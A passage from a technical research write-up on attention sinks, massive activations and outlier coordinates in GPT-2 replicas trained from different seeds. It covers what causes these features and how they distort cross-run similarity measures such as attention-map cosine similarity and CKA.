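A single match would mean little. Matches in two or more of the ten pairs would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so they would suggest that the models' initial weights are related or that the analysis contains an error. Finding no matches would fit the symmetry argument but support it only weakly, since most coordinates would also fail to match if outliers merely preferred some large group of coordinates.

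The earliest checkpoint, from step 10, could also test Dial's explanation, because its weights should still be close to their initial values. The test would average each coordinate across the token embeddings, weighting each token by its frequency in the training text, and then rank the 768 averages by size. If the initial imbalance does not matter, the final outliers should have random ranks, and the chance that all three are in the top 50 is about 1 in 3,800. For the massive activations, the entries of the first position embedding should also be ranked by size, since the released model's circuit starts there.

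### Whether data order matters once the initial weights are fixed

The symmetry argument does not apply to two runs with the same initial weights, because their coordinates already differ from one another in the same ways. For example, the same coordinate has an extreme initial value for " the" in both runs. Both runs might therefore develop the same outliers. But the order of the texts could still affect which of several coordinates with similar starting values becomes an outlier, particularly in the first few thousand steps, when the leading coordinate can change.

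The closest evidence comes from Puccetti and colleagues, who trained three BERT-medium models from the same initial weights on differently prepared text. They counted a coordinate as an outlier only if removing it also reduced accuracy by an unusual amount.

| Training text | Outliers |
|---|---|
| Separator token after every sentence | 281, 378 |
| Separator token only after every 256 tokens | 378 |
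| Separator after every sentence, many common tokens replaced by rare ones | 353, 362 |

The first two models share an outlier at coordinate 378, which is unrelated to coordinate 378 in GPT-2. BERT-medium has 512 coordinates, so one randomly placed outlier would match either of a random pair only 0.4% of the time. The shared initial weights probably made coordinate 378 likely to become an outlier. Reducing the number of separators about tenfold did not displace it, but the heavier change to the text did. Data can therefore affect where outliers appear when the initial weights are fixed, even though it cannot favour any coordinate across all seeds. However, all three models saw different text, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of data order.

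*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) suggests that shared initial weights have lasting effects even when the data order changes. Tang, Anand and Paulo gave one Pythia-160M model a preference for an animal, then trained a second model on number sequences generated by the first. The second model's preference for that animal exceeded that of every control model in 97% of runs when both started as the same trained model, in 47% when they shared initial weights but not data order, and in 16% when they shared data order but not initial weights. Models with the same initial weights evidently remain more compatible, but this does not show that their outliers are in the same coordinates.

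The three PolyPythias runs that change only the data order, which Tang and colleagues also used, could settle the question that the Stanford replicas cannot. Each model has 768 coordinates, so the top-three lists of any two runs would share at least one coordinate by chance only 1.2% of the time, and even a few matches would be informative.

The reverse comparison, with new initial weights and the same data order, requires the new weights to be independent of the original ones. As a check, the correlation between each weight matrix at step 0 and its counterpart in the original model should be close to zero. If the new weights were only a slightly altered copy, the outliers could stay in the same coordinates for that reason alone.

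## What decides whether outliers appear and how large they grow

The seed determines which coordinates become outliers, but it may have little effect on whether a run develops them, when they appear or how large they grow. Their presence, timing and size can also vary separately. For example, two replicas could both have an attention sink while the massive activation behind it reaches 3,000 in one and 1,000 in the other.

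### Evidence from the Stanford replicas

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared the Stanford replicas neuron by neuron. A neuron here is one of the hidden units inside an MLP, not a coordinate of the residual stream. They recorded every neuron over 100 million tokens and looked for pairs in different seeds that respond to the same text. Neuron i of a reference model counts as universal if

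(1/4) Σ_m ( max_j ρ_ij − max_j ρ′_ij ) > 0.5

where m runs over the other four seeds, ρ_ij is the correlation with neuron j of model m, and ρ′_ij is the correlation after a random rotation has mixed that model's neurons. The subtraction removes the agreement that would exist even if individual neurons had no special role.

In Arwen, the Medium model with seed 21, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the correlation test. In Alias, the small model with the same seed, 4.16% did. Gurnee and colleagues also counted 105 neurons that respond to the start of the sequence, many of them near duplicates. Most of the neurons with the largest weights in Arwen were of this kind. This fits Dial's finding that a few hidden units with large output weights build the spike in coordinate 447 of OpenAI's model. But the correlations excluded beginning-of-sequence tokens, so they do not show whether these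 neurons behave alike at the first position in different seeds.

The most relevant result for attention sinks concerns neurons that switch heads off. The output of a head at position i is

o_i = a_i1 W_O v_1 + Σ_j a_ij W_O v_j, with j running from 2 to i

where W_O is the head's output matrix. In Arwen's median head, W_O v_1 was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A head that puts 95% of its attention on the first position therefore writes at most about a tenth of its usual output into the residual stream.

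Gurnee and colleagues scored each neuron by how directly its output pushes a head's queries towards the first position's key. They then removed the highest-scoring layer 4 neuron's contribution from the input of one layer 5 head. The head attended less to the first position, and the norm of its output increased. They found five more such pairs of neurons and heads, all in Arwen.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five small models through training. On average, 4.74% of neurons were universal at step 100,000, 5.56% at step 200,000 and 5.71% at step 300,000. The figure at step 100,000 was already 83% of the figure at step 300,000, so most universal neurons must have emerged in the first quarter of training. These percentages are not comparable with the earlier 4.16%, because Nandan and colleagues required a match with only one other model at a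 time. More than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at the next checkpoint, and more than 90% did in layers 10 and 11.

Nandan and colleagues found that removing the universal neurons of the first layer raised the loss far more than removing those of any other layer. The first layer's MLP is also where OpenAI's GPT-2 small marks the first position. The two facts may be unrelated, since first-layer neurons also recognise individual words and the study did not measure attention. In the control experiment, removing all the other neurons, about 95% of the total, reportedly made little difference to the predictions, which is hard to believe of a working model.

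| Result | Models that support it |
|---|---|
| 1.3% to 4.2% of neurons are universal | Alias and Arwen, each compared with the other four seeds of its size |
| 105 neurons respond to the start of the sequence | One reference model, apparently Arwen |
| Some neurons switch heads off, and the first position's output is 19.4 times shorter | Arwen only |
| Neurons that promote particular words give way to neurons that suppress them near the last layer | All five Medium models |
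| The share of universal neurons rises slightly after step 100,000 | All five small models, with Alias as the reference |

Only one result in the table treats all five seeds equally, and it concerns word prediction rather than the sink. Direct evidence of a sink that switches heads off comes from a single Stanford model, so its presence in the other nine models is inferred from what generally produces sinks.

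### What produces a sink

Gu and colleagues trained a series of small Llama-style models on 5 billion tokens each, over 20,000 steps, changing one thing at a time. Each model had 10 layers, 768 coordinates and about 60 million non-embedding parameters. The table gives the share of sink heads, which give the first position more than 30% of their attention on average.

| Change | Sink heads | Validation loss |
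|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Learned position embeddings, as in GPT-2 | 33.1% | 3.79 |
| No position information | 20.4% | 3.81 |
| No weight decay (standard value 0.1) | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| Weight decay of 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| Weight decay of 2.0 | 6.1% | 4.23 |
| Extra learned key whose value is zero | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid in place of softmax, weights free to have any sum | 0.4% | 3.70 |
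| Sigmoid in place of softmax, weights scaled to sum to one | 30.2% | 3.74 |

The last two rows show that the main cause is the requirement that attention weights add up to one. Dropping it removes both the sink and the massive activations without raising the loss, while replacing the softmax with another function that keeps the requirement does not remove the sink. Adding an extra key with a value of zero has the same effect as dropping the requirement because heads can harmlessly put their attention there instead, and 73% of heads used it as a sink. At 1 billion parameters, a sigmoid whose weights need not add up to one still cut the share of sink heads from 45.1% to 2.5%, but the loss was slightly higher (3.10 against 3.07).

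The training data affect both whether a sink forms and where. Gu and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed and reduced the amount of distinct text in stages, down to 50 million tokens, and the sink eventually disappeared. When the first two tokens of every training text were random, 14.1% of heads had a sink at the second position and 2.0% at the first. Putting one fixed token in the second or third position of every text moved the sink to that position. A low learning rate delayed and weakened the sink, but batch size made no difference.

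*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports similar experiments on a much larger scale, with Llama-style models of 7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The share of heads that were sink heads rose with the size of each head's query and key vectors, from 4.1% with 8 numbers per vector to 37.7% with 64, as in GPT-2, and 46.0% with 128. Giving each head a gate, a learned multiplier that depends on the current token's residual stream, cut the share from 46.0% to 6.4% without changing the perplexity. This supports the idea that heads use the first position as an off switch, because few heads become sink heads when a gate can turn them off instead.

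*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the sink's normal position at the first token to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. Every later token's output averages several value vectors, and an average varies less than a single vector. In LLaMA2-7B, Li and colleagues stopped the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, and it became a new sink. Exaggerating how far that token's attention output differed from the average also made it a sink, but only making the output vector longer did not.

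However, Ran-Milo and colleagues removed the sink in OpenAI's GPT-2 small by replacing the first position embedding, without changing the causal mask. The mask may therefore explain why the sink forms at the first position during training, while in the trained model the sink depends on that position's learned embedding.

All the Stanford models use a causal mask, softmax attention and 64-dimensional heads, and all were trained on billions of tokens, so it would be surprising if any of them lacked an attention sink. The strength of the sink in each model is harder to predict, partly because these models divide their attention scores by the layer number.

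### When outliers arise

In Gu and colleagues' standard run, the attention sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 (1 to 2 billion tokens), then strengthened. Last-layer outliers appeared later in Pythia-12B. Macocco and colleagues counted its last-layer outlier dimensions at several training checkpoints and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly with and without those dimensions.

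| Step | Outlier dimensions | Also outliers at the end | Accuracy | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4% | 26.5% |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| End of training | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

Only 11 of the 38 outliers at step 4,000 were still outliers at the end, so a list of last-layer outliers from an early checkpoint is a poor guide to those in the finished model. The massive coordinates at the first position seem to settle sooner. In Pythia-410M, the final top three were in place by about step 4,000.

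Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) plots the largest absolute value in the residual stream over training for Pythia models with 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters. This value rises quickly, peaks and then slowly declines. In the 125-million-parameter model, the peak comes later than in smaller models and the decline is gentler. Two replicas with identical training histories could therefore differ in their largest values if they are compared at different steps.

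For the Stanford models, these dates can only be estimated. If the released runs used 512 texts of 1,024 tokens per step, like Stanford CRFM's demonstration run, 1 to 2 billion tokens correspond to steps 1,900 to 3,800. Each Pythia step would then contain about four times as many tokens, so Pythia's step 4,000 would match about step 16,000 of the Stanford runs by token count. It is unclear whether tokens or steps better predict the timing, but by either measure the period of interest falls before step 20,000, where the Stanford checkpoints are closest together. Nandan and colleagues used only checkpoints from after this period.

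### Useful mechanism or by-product of training

The evidence that outliers serve a function is clearest for those in the last layer. They favoured frequent words in five of the eight models that Macocco and colleagues studied. In Pythia-12B, setting the 36 outliers among the 5,120 final coordinates to zero lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, whereas removing 36 random coordinates changed it by at most 0.1 points. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outliers and set the other coordinates to zero, the model predicted " the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts.

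The outliers raise the scores of common words by a roughly constant amount, whatever the context. When Pythia-12B correctly predicted " States", they raised the score of " the" by about as much as when it predicted " the", but the other coordinates outweighed them. Favoring common words is a sensible default, since " the" and " a" alone were the right answer for 7.5% of the texts.

The order of events does not fit easily with a purely functional explanation, though. The model already had 38 outliers at step 4,000, but removing them then made it only 0.4 points worse, and it came to depend on them later. Perhaps training first enlarged some coordinates for other reasons, and the model began to rely on them afterwards. But a benefit of 0.4 points may also have been enough to start the process, so the table does not show which explanation is right.

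GPT-2 was not among the eight models and may not behave like most of them. Of the eight, only OPT-13B and Gemma-9B use a single matrix for input and output embeddings, as GPT-2 does, and removing their outliers lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and Macocco and colleagues don't settle what causes the differences. Running the same removal test on the Stanford models would show which group they belong to.

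For massive activations at the first position, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* makes the case for a by-product. If these values existed to create the sink, the two should grow and shrink together. In the 7-billion-parameter models they often did not:

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
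| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Learning rate cut to a quarter | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Longer average of squared gradients in Adam (β₂ = 0.999) | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| Extra normalisation of each sublayer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| No training loss on the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Extra normalisation shrank the spike to a seventh of its size but left the sink almost as strong. In the last row, the spike was ten times larger and the sink much weaker. That row needs some caution, because the model was trained with no loss on early positions and so never learned to predict there, and sink measurements often use short texts. The other rows are enough to show that a bigger spike does not mean a stronger sink.

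A by-product of training such as the spike can still become part of a working circuit in a finished model. OpenAI's GPT-2 small builds the first position's key largely from its three massive coordinates, and its sink weakens by about a third when the keys cannot use them. A large spike is not necessary, though, since a model trained from the start with extra normalisation had only a small one and predicted as well as the standard model. Removing the spike after training can do more harm. Zeroing the massive activations wrecked LLaMA2-7B's predictions, although it barely affected GPT-2's.

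Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose that the sink itself makes the spike grow. During training, the gradient that reaches the first position's value vector in a head is

∂L/∂v_1 = Σ_i a_i1 g_i

where g_i is the gradient at the head's output for position i. A position that receives attention from every later token therefore also collects gradients from all of them. The normalisation before the sublayer divides the gradient by roughly the size of the residual stream at that position, so a larger residual stream weakens the concentrated gradient. On this view, the massive activation is a kind of shock absorber.

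Chen and Yao tested this on Llama-style models with about 100 and 300 million parameters by shrinking short value vectors further:

v̂ = v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

The first position's value vector is usually short, so the change mainly weakens the gradient that reaches it. As predicted, the sinks stayed strong and the massive activations became smaller. But the change also makes it easier for the first position to contribute almost nothing to a head's output. If large activations partly serve to keep that contribution small, the same result would follow even if gradients played no role.

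The evidence suggests that attention sinks form because they give heads a way to switch off, which softmax attention otherwise lacks. A spike is one way of building a sink, and its size seems to depend mostly on details of training.

### Why the size of a spike can vary so much

LayerNorm makes a model insensitive to the exact size of a large spike. Let s be the spike and r the length of the vector formed by the other 767 coordinates. If we ignore the small effect of subtracting the mean, the spike comes out of LayerNorm, before the learned gain, as

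y = √768 · s / √(s² + r²)

The other coordinates shrink to a typical size of r/√(s² + r²). With r = 100, the results are:

| Spike before LayerNorm | Spike after LayerNorm | Typical size of the other coordinates after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.6 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 26.3 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 27.6 | 0.10 |
| 3,000 | 27.7 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 27.7 | 0.01 |

Cutting the spike from 3,000 to 1,000 changes the next sublayer's input in that coordinate by less than half a percent. The other coordinates of that input become three times larger but stay small. The loss should therefore be about the same for either spike size.

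The same formula gives the effect of a small change in the spike:

dy/ds = √768 · r² / (s² + r²)^(3/2)

This is about 0.00027 at 1,000 and 27 times smaller, 0.00001, at 3,000. The drop sharpens a puzzle that Dial raised in *The Curious Case of the BOS Token*. Coordinate 447 must have still been growing at 2,950 to reach 3,000, yet those last 50 units raised its value after LayerNorm by only 0.0005.

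Adam may explain this, because it lets a tiny gradient that always points the same way move a weight about as fast as a large one. The small squared gradients that Kaul and colleagues found in the weights feeding outlier coordinates are consistent with this. Weight decay counteracts this growth, which would explain why the largest value tripled in the 7-billion-parameter model without it. This explanation is only a sketch, because the same weights also process every other position and receive gradients from those positions.

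When Dial continued training from OpenAI's weights, the spike fell from 3,000 to 1,000. Dial's retraining runs used OpenWebText, with 491,520 tokens per step. Each sample started with a new document, and tokens could attend only within their own document. Dial suspects that the optimiser caused the drop, because its running averages restarted from zero. But the text and the treatment of documents also changed, so the cause is uncertain. Longer training alone could also explain the drop, since the largest value halved in the 7-billion-parameter model when the number of tokens doubled, and Conjecture found a slow decline in Pythia.

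Dial also trained GPT-2 from scratch, but the loss of these baseline runs diverged at around 8 billion tokens. As the loss diverged, the largest activation grew out of control and attention to the first position weakened. Two of the three runs branched off from the other at about 6 billion tokens, so the failures are not independent. Dial lists a coding error, a fragile learning rate and an unlucky start as possible causes. The activation spike could be a symptom of the collapse or its cause. A very large activation in a new replica is a reason to check its loss curve, particularly because some of Stanford's runs had attention scores that overflowed.

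The variant with a learned vector at the first position trained without this problem and reached a loss below 3 within 14 billion tokens. It kept a sink even though no value at that position exceeded 3 in magnitude. But the learned vectors were sparse, with a few entries much larger than the rest, and LayerNorm's output depends only on the coordinates' relative sizes. A coordinate of 3 also becomes 27.7 after LayerNorm when the others have a combined norm of 0.1. The variant therefore shows that a sink does not require values in the thousands, but not that a sink can exist without a dominant coordinate.

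The best available measurement suggests that outlier size differs only moderately between replicas, even if the loss barely constrains it. Li and colleagues trained a 152-million-parameter Llama-style model on OpenWebText with four seeds and divided the first position's largest absolute value by its mean absolute value in every layer. The ratio averaged 82.7, with a standard deviation of 8.1 between runs. With four runs, that mean and standard deviation imply that no run's ratio was below about 68. A vector of ordinary random numbers would have a ratio of about 4, so all four seeds developed outliers.

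A spread of 10% is small compared with the effect of changing the design. When Li and colleagues normalised each head's output, the ratio fell to 33.7, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The seeds shared an optimiser, a learning rate and a training length, which may determine the size of the outliers fairly closely even though the loss does not. The ratio is an average over layers and does not directly measure absolute values, so the spikes could vary more. Still, the seed would not normally explain a spike in one of the five small Stanford models that was a third as large as those in the others.

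The table separates what researchers have measured, mostly in models other than GPT-2, from what those measurements suggest about GPT-2 replicas.

| Factor | Measured | Inferred for GPT-2 replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Sinks nearly vanish when attention weights need not sum to one (Gu and colleagues). Extra normalisation shrinks the spike but not the sink (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*). The released GPT-2 small relies on its query bias and first position embedding (Ran-Milo and colleagues). | All replicas of the standard design develop a sink and large values at the first position. |
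| Data | Too little text prevents a sink, and altered opening tokens move it (Gu and colleagues). | A new order of the same texts changes neither the presence of outliers nor their rough size. |
| Optimiser | Learning rate, weight decay and β₂ change sink strength and spike size, not always in the same direction (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*). | Different settings may explain a difference in spike size between OpenAI's model and Stanford's. |
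| Training length | Sinks appear within 1 to 2 billion tokens (Gu and colleagues). The largest values can shrink later (Conjecture). | Most outliers form before step 20,000 in the Stanford runs, and spike sizes are comparable only at equal steps. |
| Seed | The ratio of largest to mean value varied by about 10% across four Llama-style runs (Li and colleagues). | The seed decides the coordinates, changes the size moderately and does not decide whether outliers appear. |

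## Comparing attention maps and residual streams between runs

GPT-2 replicas probably all develop an attention sink and large values at the first position, though the coordinates holding those values differ between replicas. As a result, unrelated attention heads can look alike on similarity metrics because they share the sink, and unrelated residual streams can look almost identical because they all have large values at the same position.

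### How the Mila study compared attention heads

Researchers at Mila compared heads across seeds in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026). They trained 13 designs with two optimisers each, making 26 combinations. Twelve of the designs have 2, 4 or 8 layers, with 8 or 16 heads per layer, and with or without MLPs, and the thirteenth is GPT-2 small. The optimisers were Adam without weight decay and AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step. They trained each combination from different seeds, 50 times for the smaller designs and five times for GPT-2 small.

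The ten GPT-2 small models were trained on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, and their weights are public. They use OpenAI's attention formula, without the division by layer number in Stanford's version. Their configuration uses separate matrices for input and output embeddings, whereas GPT-2 uses one matrix for both.

The team ran the models on 100 prompts of 15 to 80 tokens. For a prompt of T tokens, a head's attention weights form a T × T matrix, where row i holds the weights from position i. The similarity of two heads is the cosine similarity of their flattened matrices. The team also used this score, averaged over prompts, to match heads between runs. Attention maps are easy to compare between runs because their rows and columns are token positions, which mean the same thing in every run.

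Heads in the middle layers were the least stable across seeds. In the 8-layer and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was roughly 40% to 80% of the way through the network, or layers 5 to 9 in GPT-2 small. Middle-layer heads also differed most from the other heads in their own layer. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and in all models without MLPs, usually with almost no change in perplexity. In deeper layers, unstable heads tended to matter more for the model's predictions, although the correlations were small and noisy.

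### How a shared sink inflates the score

Suppose that two heads each give 0.563 of their attention to the first position, the average sink score in OpenAI's GPT-2 small. Each spreads the remaining 0.437 evenly over ten other positions, and the two sets of ten do not overlap. The heads have nothing in common except the sink. For this row of the attention matrix, the cosine similarity is

0.563² / (0.563² + 10 × 0.0437²) = 0.317 / 0.336 = 0.94

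The sink dominates because the formula squares the weights. One weight of 0.563 counts for far more than ten weights of 0.0437, even though the ten add up to almost as much attention. The score rises steeply with the strength of the sink:

| Attention to the first position, both heads | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.563 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 |

Matching heads by this score can also pair heads that attend to quite different words. If most heads in a layer have a strong sink, a head's scores with all its candidates are close to 1, and small differences in sink strength can decide which candidate is chosen.

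The first rows of the matrix raise the score even without a sink. The first row is the same for every head, and the next few rows offer little choice. If two heads each attend to one randomly chosen available position per row, the expected similarity is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) / T

which is 0.46 for 5 tokens and 0.09 for 50. The Mila researchers found that middle-layer heads became less stable as they lengthened prompts from 5 to 50 words. Part of that decline may be simple arithmetic.

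### What the sink could explain in the Mila results

The study's appendices give each step of the similarity calculation for heads within one run, and no step removes the first column. The comparison between runs presumably works the same way. If so, several of the findings could partly reflect differences in sink strength.

AdamW's advantage in stability is the clearest example of a result that a stronger attention sink could explain. Weight decay of 0.1 strengthened the sink in the Llama-style models of Gu and colleagues and in the 7-billion-parameter models of *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. A stronger sink would make heads look more stable even if the rest of their attention varied just as much between seeds. The Mila researchers also found that AdamW reduces the size of the heads' outputs, and they attributed the gain in stability to AdamW limiting their growth. But a stronger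 sink could also reduce the outputs, because the first position's value vectors are usually short.

GPT-2 small also used a different learning rate for each optimiser, 0.00005 for Adam and 0.0001 for AdamW, while the smaller models used 0.0001 for both. Gu and colleagues found that a low learning rate delays and weakens the sink, so the lower rate could also have weakened the sinks in the Adam versions of GPT-2 small. The comparison at this size therefore does not isolate the effect of weight decay.

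Attention sinks could also produce a correlation between a head's instability across runs and its importance. A head that attends almost entirely to the first position adds little to the residual stream, so removing it should do little harm. It would also look stable, because its counterparts in other runs have the same sink. Heads that attend elsewhere would look less stable and matter more.

The low stability of the middle layers is harder to explain this way. In OpenAI's GPT-2 small, the sink is strong in layers 4 to 11, which should raise the scores of middle-layer heads, both between runs and within a layer. The study found the opposite in both comparisons. Either the sinks in these models are distributed differently across layers, or the middle-layer heads differ so much that their scores are low despite the sink. In the second case, removing the first column of the attention maps would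 make the middle layers look even less stable.

The code and weights are public, so anyone can repeat the analysis without the first column of the attention maps. If AdamW still has an advantage in the smaller models, where the learning rates match, the attention sink does not explain that advantage.

### Why residual streams need a different comparison

Unlike token positions, residual-stream coordinates have no common meaning across runs. Two replicas could therefore represent exactly the same information even if their same-numbered coordinates were almost uncorrelated.

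Renumbering the coordinates would fix this only if each coordinate in one run matched a single coordinate in the other. That may be true of the outliers, which fall on single coordinates. Other features can point in any direction, so one coordinate in the first run may correspond to a mixture of hundreds in the second.

The usual solution is to check whether tokens with similar vectors in one run also have similar vectors in the other. This comparison measures similarity within each run, so the runs' coordinates don't need to match. But the result depends on the similarity measure, and GPT-2's outliers distort the usual ones.

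Timkey and van Schijndel tested how much a few coordinates determine the similarities between tokens in OpenAI's GPT-2 small. They computed the cosine similarity of each token pair, removed the coordinates that contributed most, recomputed the similarities and correlated the two sets of scores. The squared correlation, r², is the share of the variation in the original scores that the remaining coordinates explain. They repeated this with Euclidean distance, removing the coordinates with the highest variance.

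| Layer | Share of average cosine similarity from top three coordinates | r² for cosine, three removed | r² for distance, one removed | r² for distance, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 16% | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.849 | 0.992 | 0.257 |
| 6 | 74% | 0.684 | 0.993 | 0.090 |
| 9 | 71% | 0.490 | 0.990 | 0.002 |
| 11 | 81% | 0.352 | 0.971 | 0.974 |
| 12 | 97% | 0.232 | 0.909 | 0.333 |

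A coordinate can raise the average similarity without affecting which pairs are most similar. If it had the same large value at every token, it would add about the same amount to every score. In layer 3, for example, three coordinates supply 70% of the average cosine similarity, but the other 765 explain 85% of the variation in similarity across pairs. By layer 12, they explain only 23%.

In layer 9, removing one coordinate hardly changes the distances, but removing three leaves almost nothing of the original pattern. Massive activations probably explain this, although the explanation does not fit layer 11. About 1.6% of random pairs in 128-token texts contain exactly one first-position token, and the distances for these pairs are far larger than the rest. The first position is extreme in three coordinates, so it still stands out when one is removed. The original distances in layer 9 therefore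 depend mostly on whether one of the two tokens is in the first position.

The published results for removing five coordinates are identical to those for removing three in every layer of every transformer, so one of the two columns may be a mistake. The general pattern would still hold if so.

The coordinates that dominate similarity may have little effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much 10,000 next-token predictions changed. In GPT-2's last layer, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had a negligible effect. Two replicas could therefore get very different similarity scores because of coordinates that hardly affect their predictions.

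### Linear CKA and the first position

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is a common way to compare relations between tokens across runs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a measure for comparing neural networks. To calculate the linear version:

1. Run both models on the same texts. Put the vectors from the first model in a matrix X and those from the second in Y, with one row per token.
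2. Subtract each column's mean.
3. For each model, make a table of the dot products between all pairs of tokens: XXᵀ and YYᵀ.
4. Flatten the two tables and compute their cosine similarity.

An equivalent formula works with coordinates instead of token pairs:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The result lies between 0 and 1. It does not change if one rotates a model's coordinates or multiplies all its activations by the same number, so it does not matter that one run has its outlier in coordinate 447 and another in coordinate 12.

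CKA avoids the numbering problem but not the effect of extreme values. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, write it as a sum over principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most:

CKA = Σ_ij λ_i λ′_j (u_i·u′_j)² / ( √(Σ_i λ_i²) · √(Σ_j λ′_j²) )

Here λ_i is the variance along component i of the first model, and u_i is the vector of the tokens' values on that component, scaled to length 1. Primed symbols are the same quantities for the second model. When one component has nearly all the variance in each model, CKA is close to (u_1·u′_1)² and depends little on the other components.

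In GPT-2, the first position can produce such a component. Suppose that every text has 20 tokens, so that 1 token in 20 is at the first position. The vectors at the first position are all the same within a run and have a length, or norm, of 3,000. All other vectors have a norm of 100, average zero and are perpendicular to the first position's vector. For a share p of first positions with norm s, and norm r elsewhere, the variance per token is:

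- between the first position and the rest: p(1 − p)s² = 0.05 × 0.95 × 3,000² = 427,500
- everything else: (1 − p)r² = 0.95 × 100² = 9,500

The difference between the first position and the rest therefore accounts for 97.8% of the variance. All first-position tokens share one value on this component, and all other tokens share another. Both runs process the same texts, so u_1 and u′_1 are identical up to sign, and (u_1·u′_1)² = 1.

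Now suppose that the runs are unrelated in every other respect. None of the terms in the numerator can be negative, so the numerator is at least 427,500². The denominator is largest when all the remaining variance lies in one direction, which gives

CKA ≥ 427,500² / (427,500² + 9,500²) = 0.9995

Two runs that agree on nothing but the location of the first position would thus appear almost identical. If the remaining variance is spread evenly over D directions, the score is about

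1 / (1 + q²/D), with q = r² / (p s²)

The table applies this formula to unrelated runs with longer texts and smaller spikes:

| Norm at first position | Tokens per text | CKA, other variance in 1 direction | CKA, other variance in 20 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 20 | 0.9995 | above 0.9999 |
| 3,000 | 128 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| 3,000 | 1,024 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 128 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
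| 1,000 | 1,024 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Longer texts dilute the effect, but not reliably. A spike of 3,000 at a single position in 1,024 is enough to give unrelated runs a score of 0.94 when the remaining variance is in 20 directions.

### When an outlier lowers the score instead

Nguyen and colleagues studied deep and wide image-recognition networks, where extreme values had the opposite effect. In many consecutive layers, a small number of images had values on the first principal component that were orders of magnitude larger than the median. These "dominant datapoints" shared simple features, which depended on the seed. One network responded strongly to images with blue backgrounds, and another with the same architecture responded strongly to images with white backgrounds. The first components of the two networks therefore had large values for different images, and CKA between the seeds was low.

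In GPT-2, the dominant datapoints are the first positions in every run, so the CKA score between runs is high. As with image models, the score mostly reflects whether the runs share the same dominant datapoints. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the most dominant 10% of images, the large blocks of similar layers disappeared from the CKA maps in all three runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

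Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how far linear CKA can fall when one model has an extreme group and the other does not. They took a set of vectors, made a copy and moved part of the copy a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m_S‖² / mean(‖x‖²) · √D

where S is the smaller of the two groups, ρ its share of the vectors, m_S its average in the centred original, and D the effective number of directions over which the original varies. For a single outlier among 10,000 vectors, the first factor is about 0.0001.

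This case could arise between GPT-2 runs. Dial's variant with a learned vector at the first position has a sink but no value there above 3. In a hypothetical comparison of such a run with a standard one on 20-token texts, every vector outside the first position is identical in the two runs and has a norm of 100, with the variance spread over 20 directions. The first-position vector has a norm of 100 in the variant and in the thousands in the standard run. The formula gives a linear CKA of 0.053 × 0.90 × 4.6, or about 0.22, although 95% of the vectors are the same. Linear CKA can therefore be much higher for two unrelated runs than for two nearly identical ones.

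Davari and colleagues took a real network's last-hidden-layer vectors for 10,000 images and moved one of them. Linear CKA between the original and altered sets dropped sharply, but only when the vector was moved far. They also retrained a network to produce CKA maps of their choice, including one in the shape of a Christmas tree, with little loss of accuracy. GPT-2 training does not optimise CKA, so the retraining experiment shows that such maps are possible but not that they are likely.

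### Is the residual stream more stable than the heads?

The Mila researchers also found that the residual stream was consistently more stable across seeds than the attention heads. They measured its stability with a CKA score for each layer, taken after attention adds its output and before the MLP. They suggest that the residual stream may be a better place to look for mechanisms that recur across runs.

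They did not use linear CKA. Their version replaces each dot product with a function of the distance between two tokens, known as an RBF kernel:

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / (2σ²) )

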